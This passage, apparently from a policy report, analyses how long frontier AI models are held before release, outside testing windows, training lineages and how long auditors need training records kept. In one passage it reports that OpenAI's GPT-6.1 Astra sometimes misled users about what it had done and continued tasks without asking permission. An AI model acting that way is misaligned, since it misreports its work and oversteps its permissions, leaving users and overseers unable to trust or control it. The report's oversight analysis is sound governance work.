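Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented internal deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that early signs in training suggested very strong capabilities. For the first time, the company arranged a 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before staff could use it widely. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

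That version was not the finished model. Anthropic took snapshots throughout training and ran most of the evaluations in the system card on the final one. Training therefore continued after 24 February and ended by 7 April, when Anthropic published the card and gave selected partners access to the model. The 42 days between those dates include some training, so the partners got access less than 42 days after training ended.

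Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Partners could use it only for cybersecurity. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Freedom Bunker calls Fable 5 "a Mythos-class model". If it was Mythos Preview under another name, 105 days passed between the model's first internal use and its general release.

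The evidence points to a different version. In April Anthropic wrote that it was still developing its next generation of general-access models and would use what it learned from Mythos Preview to release them. "Mythos-class" describes a level of capability, and two models can share that level without sharing weights. However, Tech Trenches treats the two as one product, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. The two may well share a base model, but neither description is enough to confirm it.

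If each released set of weights counts as a separate version, Mythos Preview has not been generally released, and the 105 days measure how long Anthropic's staff had this level of capability before ordinary customers did. If the two models share a base, the newest pretraining records were probably more than 105 days old on 9 June, and the oldest were older by the length of the run.

Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview, despite its limited release, on the day Anthropic announced the model. An incident that prompts an audit can therefore happen during a hold, while the developer still considers the model unreleased.

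### Models that never reach the public

GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, so the length of its hold can't be measured. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September 2026 after the company's own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 while it was still training, and never released it. The hold on a model like these has no end date, but its records keep aging and its weights may contribute to a later product.

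A limited release can also be permanent. Freedom Bunker reports that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to customers and restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. The article also repeats a claim by unnamed people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than any they have shipped. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it is consistent with what the companies have disclosed about their delays.

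The public figures make holds look shorter than they are, because the table includes only models that have been released. It omits, for example, a model that a company has held for eight months and still not released. The bias is worst for the most dangerous models, which auditors have the most reason to examine, because companies also have the strongest reasons to hold them back.

### How long outside evaluators get

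Many developers let outside groups test a model before release. The time these groups get is better documented than the hold itself, but it may not be a good estimate of how long the hold lasts. miclchen collected the published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and checked some of them by hand. The collection is convenient, but it is second-hand and covers only cases where the duration was disclosed.

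| Model | Evaluator | Time for access or testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's outside testers | About 2.5 months before release, inferred | 13 May 2024 |
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 12 September 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week | February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | February 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR | April 2025 |
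| GPT-5 | METR | First access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of testing | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 23 April 2026 |

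Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks if there are no holidays. METR first received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly four weeks before release, but its testing took three of those weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release day. The GPT-4o figure is longer, but it covers OpenAI's whole testing program, and individual testers may have had less time. Every other figure in the table is below 20 business days, including METR's three weeks (about 15 business days) for o3 and o4-mini.

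Short access limits what an evaluator can find. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

An evaluator's window is usually shorter than the hold because the developer must first produce a version worth testing and then needs time to respond to the results. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, began testing GPT-5.5 nine days after the report that pretraining had finished, and ended two weeks before the release. METR gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the model came out. The developer may also spend weeks on its own tests, safeguards and preparations to serve the model. If it releases the model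 to partners first, the evaluators may finish long before the public gets access.

Evaluators' access doesn't always fall entirely within the hold, though. OpenAI's testers received GPT-4o at different stages of training, so some of their 2.5 months came before training ended. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, not the finished model. In such cases, access could last longer than the hold. A regulator who assumed a four-week hold because the Code asks for 20 business days of testing would be confusing testing time with the hold, and the estimate would be far below the possible hold for GPT-4.

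### Reasons for longer and shorter holds

Safety work is the reason developers give most openly for a delay. Tests of Mythos Preview showed how well it could attack software, which changed the release plan. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to subscribers but held back access for software developers until it had better safeguards. A developer can often solve such a problem by adding classifiers or limiting which customers get access. If the fault lies in the model's own behavior, as OpenAI suggested with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer may have to train it further. The hold then has to be counted from a later date, because training had not ended.

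A developer also needs enough chips to serve the model. A larger model needs more computation for each answer, and chips used to serve customers cannot train the next model at the same time. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of GPUs and would therefore offer GPT-4.5 only to its most expensive subscription tier at first, with the cheaper tier to follow about a week later. A limited release needs far fewer chips than a general one, so either a chip shortage or a safety concern can lead a company to limit a release. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company's explanation, which for Mythos Preview was cybersecurity.

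Competition usually pushes developers to release sooner. A finished model earns nothing from customers while its developer holds it, and a rival may release something better. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a company can lose its whole lead during a four-month hold. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

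Competition can also lengthen a hold slightly if a company waits for the right moment to release a finished model. Freedom Bunker reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The timing could be a coincidence, but if OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, it must have already prepared its announcement. Holding a model for this reason probably adds days or weeks, because a company that waits much longer would lose the advantage.

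These pressures don't apply equally to internal use. A company can postpone sales of a model and still gain from it if its own engineers use it to write code or run experiments. That gain makes a long hold easier for the company to bear, and the model may be used to build its successor before any customer has seen it.

### Amodei's essay and its waiting periods

Amodei (2026) addressed this internal use on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

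Amodei is referring to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model improves the methods used to build AI, the resulting better model does the same, and the cycle continues without human involvement. He wrote that current models cannot yet do this alone but may be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Earlier in November, METR published findings from inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 percent of the speed-up.

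Anthropic's response is a 14-day wait that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet. During the wait, the company will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants a law that would impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company for models with substantially greater capabilities and let a government agency extend it.

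Neither wait stops a company from releasing a model. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic could sell a new model the day training finished while still barring its own researchers from using it for capability work. It could also observe the 14 days and then wait another year to release the model. If the proposed legal wait had applied to Mythos Preview and, on a generous assumption, had started with first internal use on 24 February, partners could still have received the model on 7 April. Anthropic could not have used it for capability research until 25 April under a 60-day wait, or 25 May under a 90-day one.

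The wait is meant to limit how quickly one generation of models can help build the next. If each model must wait 14 days before it helps with its successor, a company can complete at most 26 generations a year, even if all other work takes no time. A 60-day wait lowers the maximum to six, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four. As long as pretraining takes around three months, a 14-day wait lengthens each cycle only modestly. It would matter much more if AI models found ways to improve their successors through a few days of post-training. Researchers can keep using the previous model while a new one is held, so work on its successor does not have to stop.

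The essay reports other delays as well, and they affect release differently.

| Step | Length | Direct effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts its next pretraining run later | At least 6 weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | None on a finished model, though the next one will probably come later |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model in capability research | 14 days | None |
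| Proposed legal version of that wait | 60 to 90 days, extendable | None |
| Anthropic limits internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Lengthens the hold |

The pretraining delay applies to a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, while small-scale research continues. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and requires its most sensitive models to run on clusters with tightly restricted access. Amodei said the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

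Some reports combined these steps. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, with limits on its use by employees. In the passages it quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "paused the general release of new frontier models" and, separately, delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened monitoring. He gives no six-week limit for either. The six-week delay applied to a training run that had not begun, so it does not measure how long a finished model was held.

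The release pause is the only step that directly lengthens a hold, but it has the fewest dates. Amodei does not name the models, and the pause ends when Anthropic judges its classifiers good enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The pause may have started after those updates, or Anthropic may not have applied it to them.

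Two of the proposed legal principles could affect release more than the waiting period would. Amodei wants mandatory tests by a government agency or a licensed outside group, and wants authorities to be able to block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Authorities could also block training or deployment when a company's safeguards do not match a model's capabilities. These powers would not set a fixed delay, so a model that failed the tests could remain unreleased indefinitely, just as OpenAI has chosen to hold GPT-6.1 Astra indefinitely.

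### Checking the dates from outside

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the 14-day wait, the same objection it makes to the pretraining delay. Outsiders cannot see when Anthropic finishes training a model or what its researchers then do with it, and the essay does not say that anyone will count the days or log which jobs use the new model. The exemption for safety work makes checking harder, because Anthropic decides whether an experiment is about safety or capability. A test of whether a model can write better training code, for example, could serve either purpose.

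Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its October prospectus. A false statement there would carry penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something. But the prospectus came before the essay, so it provides no such support for the 14-day wait.

Embedded evaluators could do more to check the voluntary wait. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, when it could in principle have seen a schedule with a November start. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi argues that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only selected documents may be unable to tell when training ended. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge whether research counts as safety work,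 and argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution. That supports his case for a law, but it does not provide a way to check the voluntary wait in the meantime.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period with a verifiable start. A developer would send an auditor the hash of a checkpoint, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The required wait might start at 10 days and later increase to 90. The developer cannot send the hash before the weights exist, and sending it late would only delay when it may use them, so it has good reason to send the hash promptly.

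This rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it covers ordinary internal use as well as capability research. It also covers checkpoints from the middle of training. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, but staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview before the final snapshot existed. Under annawang's rule, that early version would have needed its own hash and wait. Training could continue during that wait, because the proposal does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. annawang argues that blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

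The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed a much longer version, in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could be used in AI research. Nine months is longer than any completed gap in the table of releases, and a company could easily release several newer models to customers before its own researchers were allowed to use them for AI research.

A filed hash proves that a particular set of weights existed by a certain day, but it cannot prove that the developer did not use them afterwards. An auditor would need chip usage records with fingerprints, which could show whether any logged chip loaded the weights while the model was being held. If the developer may use the model for safety research in that period, as Anthropic may, the records would also show legitimate use, and the auditor would still have to examine the jobs to find out what each was for.

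## Where a model's training history begins

Fingerprints in the logs would let an auditor trace a set of weights from the version customers use back through each earlier checkpoint. The imaginary developer's December update started from weights finished in July, which started from a base model finished in June. Some of the fine-tuning examples may have come from a model the developer built the year before. The auditor has to stop somewhere, and needs older records if more of these steps count as part of the model's training history.

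There are at least four places to stop.

| Definition | Training that counts |
|---|---|
| Final run | Only the last training run that changed the weights |
| Latest base | The pretraining stage that produced the model's own base, and all post-training since |
| Weight lineage | All training back to the first random weights, through every earlier model whose weights the developer reused |
| Teacher lineage | The weight lineage, plus the history of every model that generated training data or taught the model by distillation |

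Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn a skill this way without containing any of the teacher's weights, so an auditor who followed only the fingerprints of the student's weights would not find the teacher.

The latest base and the weight lineage start on the same day if pretraining began from random numbers, as it did for most of the models described so far. They start on different days when a developer pretrains an old base further.

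### DeepSeek-V3 and the models built on it

DeepSeek has described how several of its models descend from V3, released on 26 December 2024. R1, released on 20 January 2025, shares V3's base. In August 2025, DeepSeek trained the V3 base on about 840 billion more tokens to make a new base for V3.1, mainly so that the model could handle longer texts. For V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, it continued training from V3.1 on roughly another 946 billion tokens. This adapted the model to a form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less compute.

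R1's latest base and weight lineage both begin with V3's pretraining, but V3.2's latest base begins much later than its weight lineage. Training that base on 946 billion tokens with 37 billion active parameters took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation, one-sixteenth of V3's pretraining. An auditor who saw only that stage and the post-training would think DeepSeek had found a way to build a strong model with very little compute.

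The history goes back further through teacher models, whose outputs DeepSeek used as training data. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early reasoning model, and its V3 report says it used an older model, V2.5, to generate answers for tasks such as creative writing. DeepSeek then reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1. V2.5 descends from V2, which came out on 6 May 2024. For V3.2, DeepSeek also trained newer teachers that specialised in fields such as mathematics and coding. These all started from V3.2's own base, so they add chip-hours to the history but don't make it start earlier.

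DeepSeek has not published the day V3's training began, but the 57 days of work on the full cluster must have started by 30 October 2024 to finish before the release. The table's first row gives only the length of the final training run. For R1 this is 80 hours. For V3.2 it is the time a tenth of V3's pretraining would take, from 5.5 days on 2,048 chips to 22 days on 512. The other rows count from the latest possible start to release day, so their figures are minimums and include any hold.

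| Definition | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 0.1 months | 0.2 to 0.7 months |
| Latest base | 2.7 months | 2.1 months |
| Weight lineage | 2.7 months | 13.0 months |
| Teacher lineage | 8.5 months | 13.0 months, or 18.9 if V2.5's answers are still in the data |

The 2.1 months for V3.2 run from 29 September 2025, when DeepSeek released an experimental version that already had the new form of attention.

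Nobody outside DeepSeek can say whether V3.2's training data included any of V2.5's answers, and the length of the teacher lineage differs by six months depending on whether it did. The weight lineage is easier to establish, but it is longer than a year. On the day V3.2 came out, a log that kept only the last 365 days of records would have been missing at least the first 32 days of V3's 54-day pretraining run.

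### OpenAI Five and its retraining

OpenAI Five trained for 9.7 months. Every week or two, OpenAI's engineers changed the rules of the video game, the information the system received or the network itself, a procedure they called surgery. When they enlarged the network, they set the new weights so that it initially behaved as before, and then continued training.

The final run could therefore have lasted 9.7 months or about two weeks, depending on whether each operation started a new run. If a run is one continuous effort, it lasted 9.7 months, but a developer that wanted a short history would have an incentive to choose the two-week figure. The weight lineage is 9.7 months either way, because each altered network inherited weights from the one before it. The teacher lineage is the same length, because the system learned by playing against itself and earlier versions of itself.

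The retraining from scratch took two months, according to OpenAI's paper on the project, and all four definitions give that figure. The new system inherited the old one's design, which had taken ten months to find, but none of its weights or training data. If a model's training history included everything that influenced the model, it would include those ten months and every discarded experiment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-5.5 capped a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. That effort doesn't give GPT-5.5 a two-year training history under any of the four definitions.

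OpenAI's paper also shows how much time developers can save by reusing weights. Training from scratch after each of 20 major changes, at two months each time, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. A company under pressure to release a model this quarter will often prefer to continue from its existing weights.

### GPT-6 Astra and the base of a shelved model

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states under model dependencies that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If that is accurate, Astra's latest base and weight lineage begin at the same point.

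Astra's teacher lineage is harder to establish. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with substantial help from earlier models. Those models' own training belongs in Astra's history only if they were its teachers, meaning that they wrote training examples for it. Models that wrote the training software or suggested a better network design contributed as engineers do, and their training would stay outside the history.

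OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to reuse its base for future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) adds that OpenAI plans further rounds of reinforcement learning on that base. During internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on with a task without asking permission. OpenAI is still investigating the causes.

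A successor could start from the base model saved at the end of pretraining, or from a later checkpoint that had already been through some of the reinforcement learning. If the bad behavior came from the reinforcement learning, the successor may inherit it from the later checkpoint but not from the base model. "Reusing the base" suggests that the successor started from the end of pretraining, but companies use the word "base" loosely. An auditor could settle the question by comparing fingerprints of the weights at the start of the successor's training and at the end of pretraining, and would need records of both.

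OpenAI has since released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If it came from the 6.1 base, customers are using weights that OpenAI first trained for a model it judged unfit to release. A training history limited to the final run would omit that earlier training.

### Which GPT-5 releases share a base

Outsiders disagree about how many times OpenAI pretrained a new base for the GPT-5 series. *A week of new models*, a newsletter issue from April 2026, called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first base retrained from scratch since GPT-4.5. It said the earlier GPT-5 releases all added post-training to one shared base, but gave no source. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes the same claim about GPT-5.5's retraining.

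A commenter on the LessWrong post *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* guessed instead that GPT-5.2 had a new base, perhaps distilled from a larger model, and that GPT-5.4 added much more reinforcement learning to it. The commenter thought GPT-5.1 might still have used the base of GPT-4o, from 2024.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts how well the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). For example, if a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are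 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77.

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that Pachocki does not name about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47.

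Some readers read the chart as showing that base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. They infer that OpenAI's new pretraining reached customers with GPT-5.3, two releases earlier than the newsletter's account allows.

Pachocki does not name a GPT-5 release or say which models share weights, so the text doesn't settle the matter. Pachocki confirms a steep acceleration in 2026 in a footnote, and attributes it mostly to long-term research and computing investments. The chart places models by release or evaluation date, as Raschka notes, so it cannot show when their training began.

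The chart does count against part of the newsletter's claim, because its scores are for base models, before post-training. If GPT-5.3's base really scored lower than GPT-5.2's, OpenAI must have done some pretraining in between, so the releases differed in more than post-training. But OpenAI need not have started from random weights. DeepSeek twice pretrained its V3 base further, and if OpenAI did the same with more code in the mix, a score measured on code would improve. Both accounts could then be partly right, if OpenAI pretrained an old base further for GPT-5.3 and did not train a new one from scratch until GPT-5.5. This seems the easiest way to reconcile the evidence, though nothing public confirms it.

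Similar scores would not prove that two models share a base either, because separately trained models can predict code equally well.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If GPT-5.4 was built on GPT-4o's base model, its oldest pretraining records were at least 22 months old at release. If OpenAI had instead pretrained a new base for three months and spent two more on post-training, the oldest records would have been about five months old, plus any time the model was held before release. An auditor with a 365-day log could check all of the shorter history but none of GPT-4o's original pretraining. The knowledge-cutoff quiz can suggest that a model was trained on newer data, but not whether that data was used to train a new base or update an old one. A one-line dependency entry for each GPT-5 release, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, would show which base it used.

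### How three laws count earlier training

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies "to a preceding foundation model". In practice, this means that earlier compute still counts when a developer continues training from existing weights. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then puts it through two rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, releasing a model after each round. The second round is far below the threshold on its own, but the total for the second release is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above it.

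SB 53's wording is less clear when the base model came from another company. For example, Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from Z.ai. "The original training run" seems to include Z.ai's work, but the rest of the sentence is about what the developer itself does to the model. Prime Intellect may also be unable to find out exactly how much compute Z.ai used. SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to add the compute of teacher models.

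New York's RAISE Act now follows California's approach to later training. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, even if the student's training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Because the teacher's operations did not have to be added to the student's, an auditor would need evidence that one model was distilled from the other, but not the teacher's entire log. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may not describe the duties that take effect on 1 January 2027.

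In the European Union, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, so it leaves out the small experiments before that run. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, all later development by the same provider belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after the model goes on the market. On that reading, DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 are one model, although DeepSeek sells them under different names. OpenAI seems to read the guidelines this way too, since its data disclosures for GPT-6 Astra also cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", though it doesn't list which releases those will be. The guidelines are harder to apply if a developer pretrains an old base model again for as long as it did the first time, because the second stage is then also a large pretraining run.

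A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's work on R1 took about 5 percent of V3's chip-hours, so an outside company that had done the same work would have been well below that threshold.

The AI Act's recital on training compute also includes computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model. If an older model writes a billion tokens of examples for a new model, the computation used to write them counts toward the new model's total. The recital does not mention the computation used to train the older model, which would usually be far larger.

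### How far back an auditor should go

The best argument for following the weights is that narrower definitions are easy to exploit. A developer could train a model in ten stages of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and call every stage a new base. Each stage would be far below California's threshold, but the final weights would have received twice that amount. OpenAI Five shows that a developer can keep altering a network for months without starting again, and Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the line between training phases. A rule based on the latest base would depend on where the developer draws that line.

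A model may also inherit faults from the weights it is built on. If GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior turns out to come from its pretraining, the records that explain it will matter for every model OpenAI later builds on the same pretrained base.

The usual objection is right that a weight lineage has no maximum length, because a developer can reuse a base for years. But reuse has drawbacks, as OpenAI Five's retraining showed, so developers have a reason to start again eventually. They may still wait a long time, since GPT-5.4's lineage may be 22 months long.

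An auditor could also count the same computation more than once. V3's 2.664 million pretraining chip-hours belong to the histories of V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2, so adding up the four histories would count them as 10.7 million. This overlap doesn't matter when an auditor checks one model against a legal threshold, but an auditor comparing declared work with the number of chips a company owns must count each chip-hour only once.

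The reason to include teacher models is that a developer could otherwise hide one. Suppose a developer secretly trains a very large model, uses it to write training data for a small one, and declares only the small one. The small model's weight lineage would be accurate and complete without including the large model. An auditor could find the large model through records of the chips that generated the data, but those chips were running inference, so tracing teachers requires logs from inference chips as well as training chips. At a large company, inference chips mostly serve ordinary customers.

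Tracing a model's full teacher lineage is unworkable because teacher models can have teachers of their own, as V2.5, V3 and R1 show. Web pages also now contain so much chatbot-written text that almost any new language model has learned something from ChatGPT. The records may also belong to a competitor. *A week of new models* reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American frontier models. If he is right, part of the history of some Chinese models is in the data centers of American companies that did not agree to the distillation, and an auditor in Beijing or Brussels is unlikely to get those logs.

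A workable rule would require full records for the weight lineage and lighter records for teachers. A developer that deliberately trains on a model's outputs would log the teacher's fingerprint, or its name and version if another company owns it, and how much data it produced. The auditor would ask for the teacher's own training records only if the same developer had trained it. This rule would cover the hidden large model in the example above without requiring developers to trace every chatbot answer on the web. It would miss most of what a company gains by distilling a rival's model, and a developer could hide a teacher by training it at a subsidiary unless the rule treated the subsidiary and its parent as one developer.

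## The shortest retention period that covers a training history

To reconstruct a model's whole training history, an auditor needs the oldest record in it, which dates from the first day of pretraining. That record gets older through every later stage, so the shortest sufficient retention period is the sum of the stages:

retention period = pretraining + gaps and pauses + post-training + hold + audit delay

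The formula is arithmetic on dates and does not come from a law or a published proposal. The imaginary developer spent 100 days on pretraining and 53 on post-training, with no gap between them, and then held the model for 60 days, so its first log entry was 213 days old at general release. If the release prompts an audit and the auditor takes 30 days to secure the records, the developer must keep each entry for at least 243 days.

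The 113 days between the end of pretraining and release already include the 53 days of post-training. Adding those 53 days again would make the first entry 266 days old at release instead of 213. Pauses need a separate term only if the run length is calculated from chip-hours. If the model uses an older base, the count starts on the first day of that base's pretraining, and any time the base sat unused before the new post-training counts as a gap.

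The formula assumes that general release prompts the audit. If an incident eight months after release prompts it instead, the formula must add those eight months. A model can stay on the market for years, so no fixed period covers every possible incident.

### GPT-4 as a worked case

GPT-4 is one of the few frontier models with public figures for both the training time and the wait before release, though both figures are uncertain. The leaked range for its training time has a midpoint of 95 days. OpenAI reported that training finished in August 2022, which was 195 to 225 days before the release on 14 March 2023.

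95 + 195 = 290 days

95 + 225 = 320 days

Post-training doesn't need to be added separately, because any fine-tuning after August falls within the 195 to 225 days already counted. Using the leak's full range of 90 to 100 days widens the result slightly, to between 285 and 325 days.

These figures don't allow for a delay before an audit. With NVIDIA's default setting of 365 days, the first entries would have survived for 45 to 75 days after release, until between 28 April and 28 May 2023. A log secured in June would have been missing the start of pretraining. On release day, a 90-day log would have reached back only to mid-December 2022, more than three months after the reported end of training.

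### Three scenarios

Most frontier developers publish less than OpenAI did about GPT-4, so a regulator would have to plan with scenarios. The last column of the table shows how the total changes with other plausible figures from public cases.

| Scenario | Pretraining | Post-training and pauses | Hold | Age of oldest record at release | Range from public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 7 months | 4 to 10.5 months |
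| Long | 6 months | 3 months | 7 months | 16 months | 13 to 18 months |
| Upper economic bound | 14 months | 3 months | 7 months | 24 months | 22 to 26 months |

The typical scenario has three months of pretraining, which matches the six largest runs with listed durations, and two months of post-training, which matches INTELLECT-3. The two-month hold is a compromise because the cases vary widely. GPT-5.5 reached subscribers about a month after its pretraining was reported finished. If that pretraining took 95 days, its oldest record was about four months old at release, compared with 9.5 to 10.5 months for GPT-4.

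The long scenario's six months of pretraining come from Falcon-180B. Its three months of post-training would cover an effort like INTELLECT-3's plus an interruption of 39 days, the longest that OpenAI's 2026 pauses could have been. The seven-month hold comes from GPT-4 and probably includes some post-training, so the 16-month total may count a few weeks twice. The total falls to 13 months if GPT-4's interval of 225 days covers both post-training and the hold, and rises to 18 if post-training is counted separately and the hold lasts 264 days, the minimum for GPT-2's.

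The upper scenario starts with a training run of 14.2 months, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the longest run that makes economic sense. No language model in the public record took that long to pretrain, so this scenario is a stress test rather than a forecast.

The next table adds the audit delay. In the last three rows, the developer finished pretraining the base model 12 months before starting the new model's post-training.

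| Scenario | 1-month audit delay | 6-month audit delay | 12-month audit delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Long | 17 months | 22 months | 28 months |
| Upper economic bound | 25 months | 30 months | 36 months |
| Typical, year-old base | 20 months | 25 months | 31 months |
| Long, year-old base | 29 months | 34 months | 40 months |
| Upper economic bound, year-old base | 37 months | 42 months | 48 months |

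A 365-day log is long enough in only one of these 18 cases, the typical scenario with a one-month audit delay.

The retention period is a sum, so the terms that vary most affect it most. Between scenarios, post-training varies by only one month and the hold before release by five. Pretraining varies by 11 months, but mainly because of a 14-month run that nobody is known to have attempted. Reusing a base model adds 12 months in the table, and developers already do this. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out at least 13 months after the start of the pretraining it inherited, and GPT-5.4's inherited pretraining may have started 22 months before its release. Reuse is therefore probably the largest term in practice, and it has no natural maximum.

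The next term is the audit delay, the only one that a regulator directly controls. The auditor only has to secure a copy of the records within the retention period and can finish analyzing them later. A legal order to preserve the records could cut the delay from months to days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a similar approach for the activity logs of AI agents, in which developers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needed them.

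### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Retention periods also have to match how inspectors would use the records. Shavit's 2023 proposal, which describes this use in detail, would let a government check whether a developer had secretly carried out a large training run that broke agreed rules.

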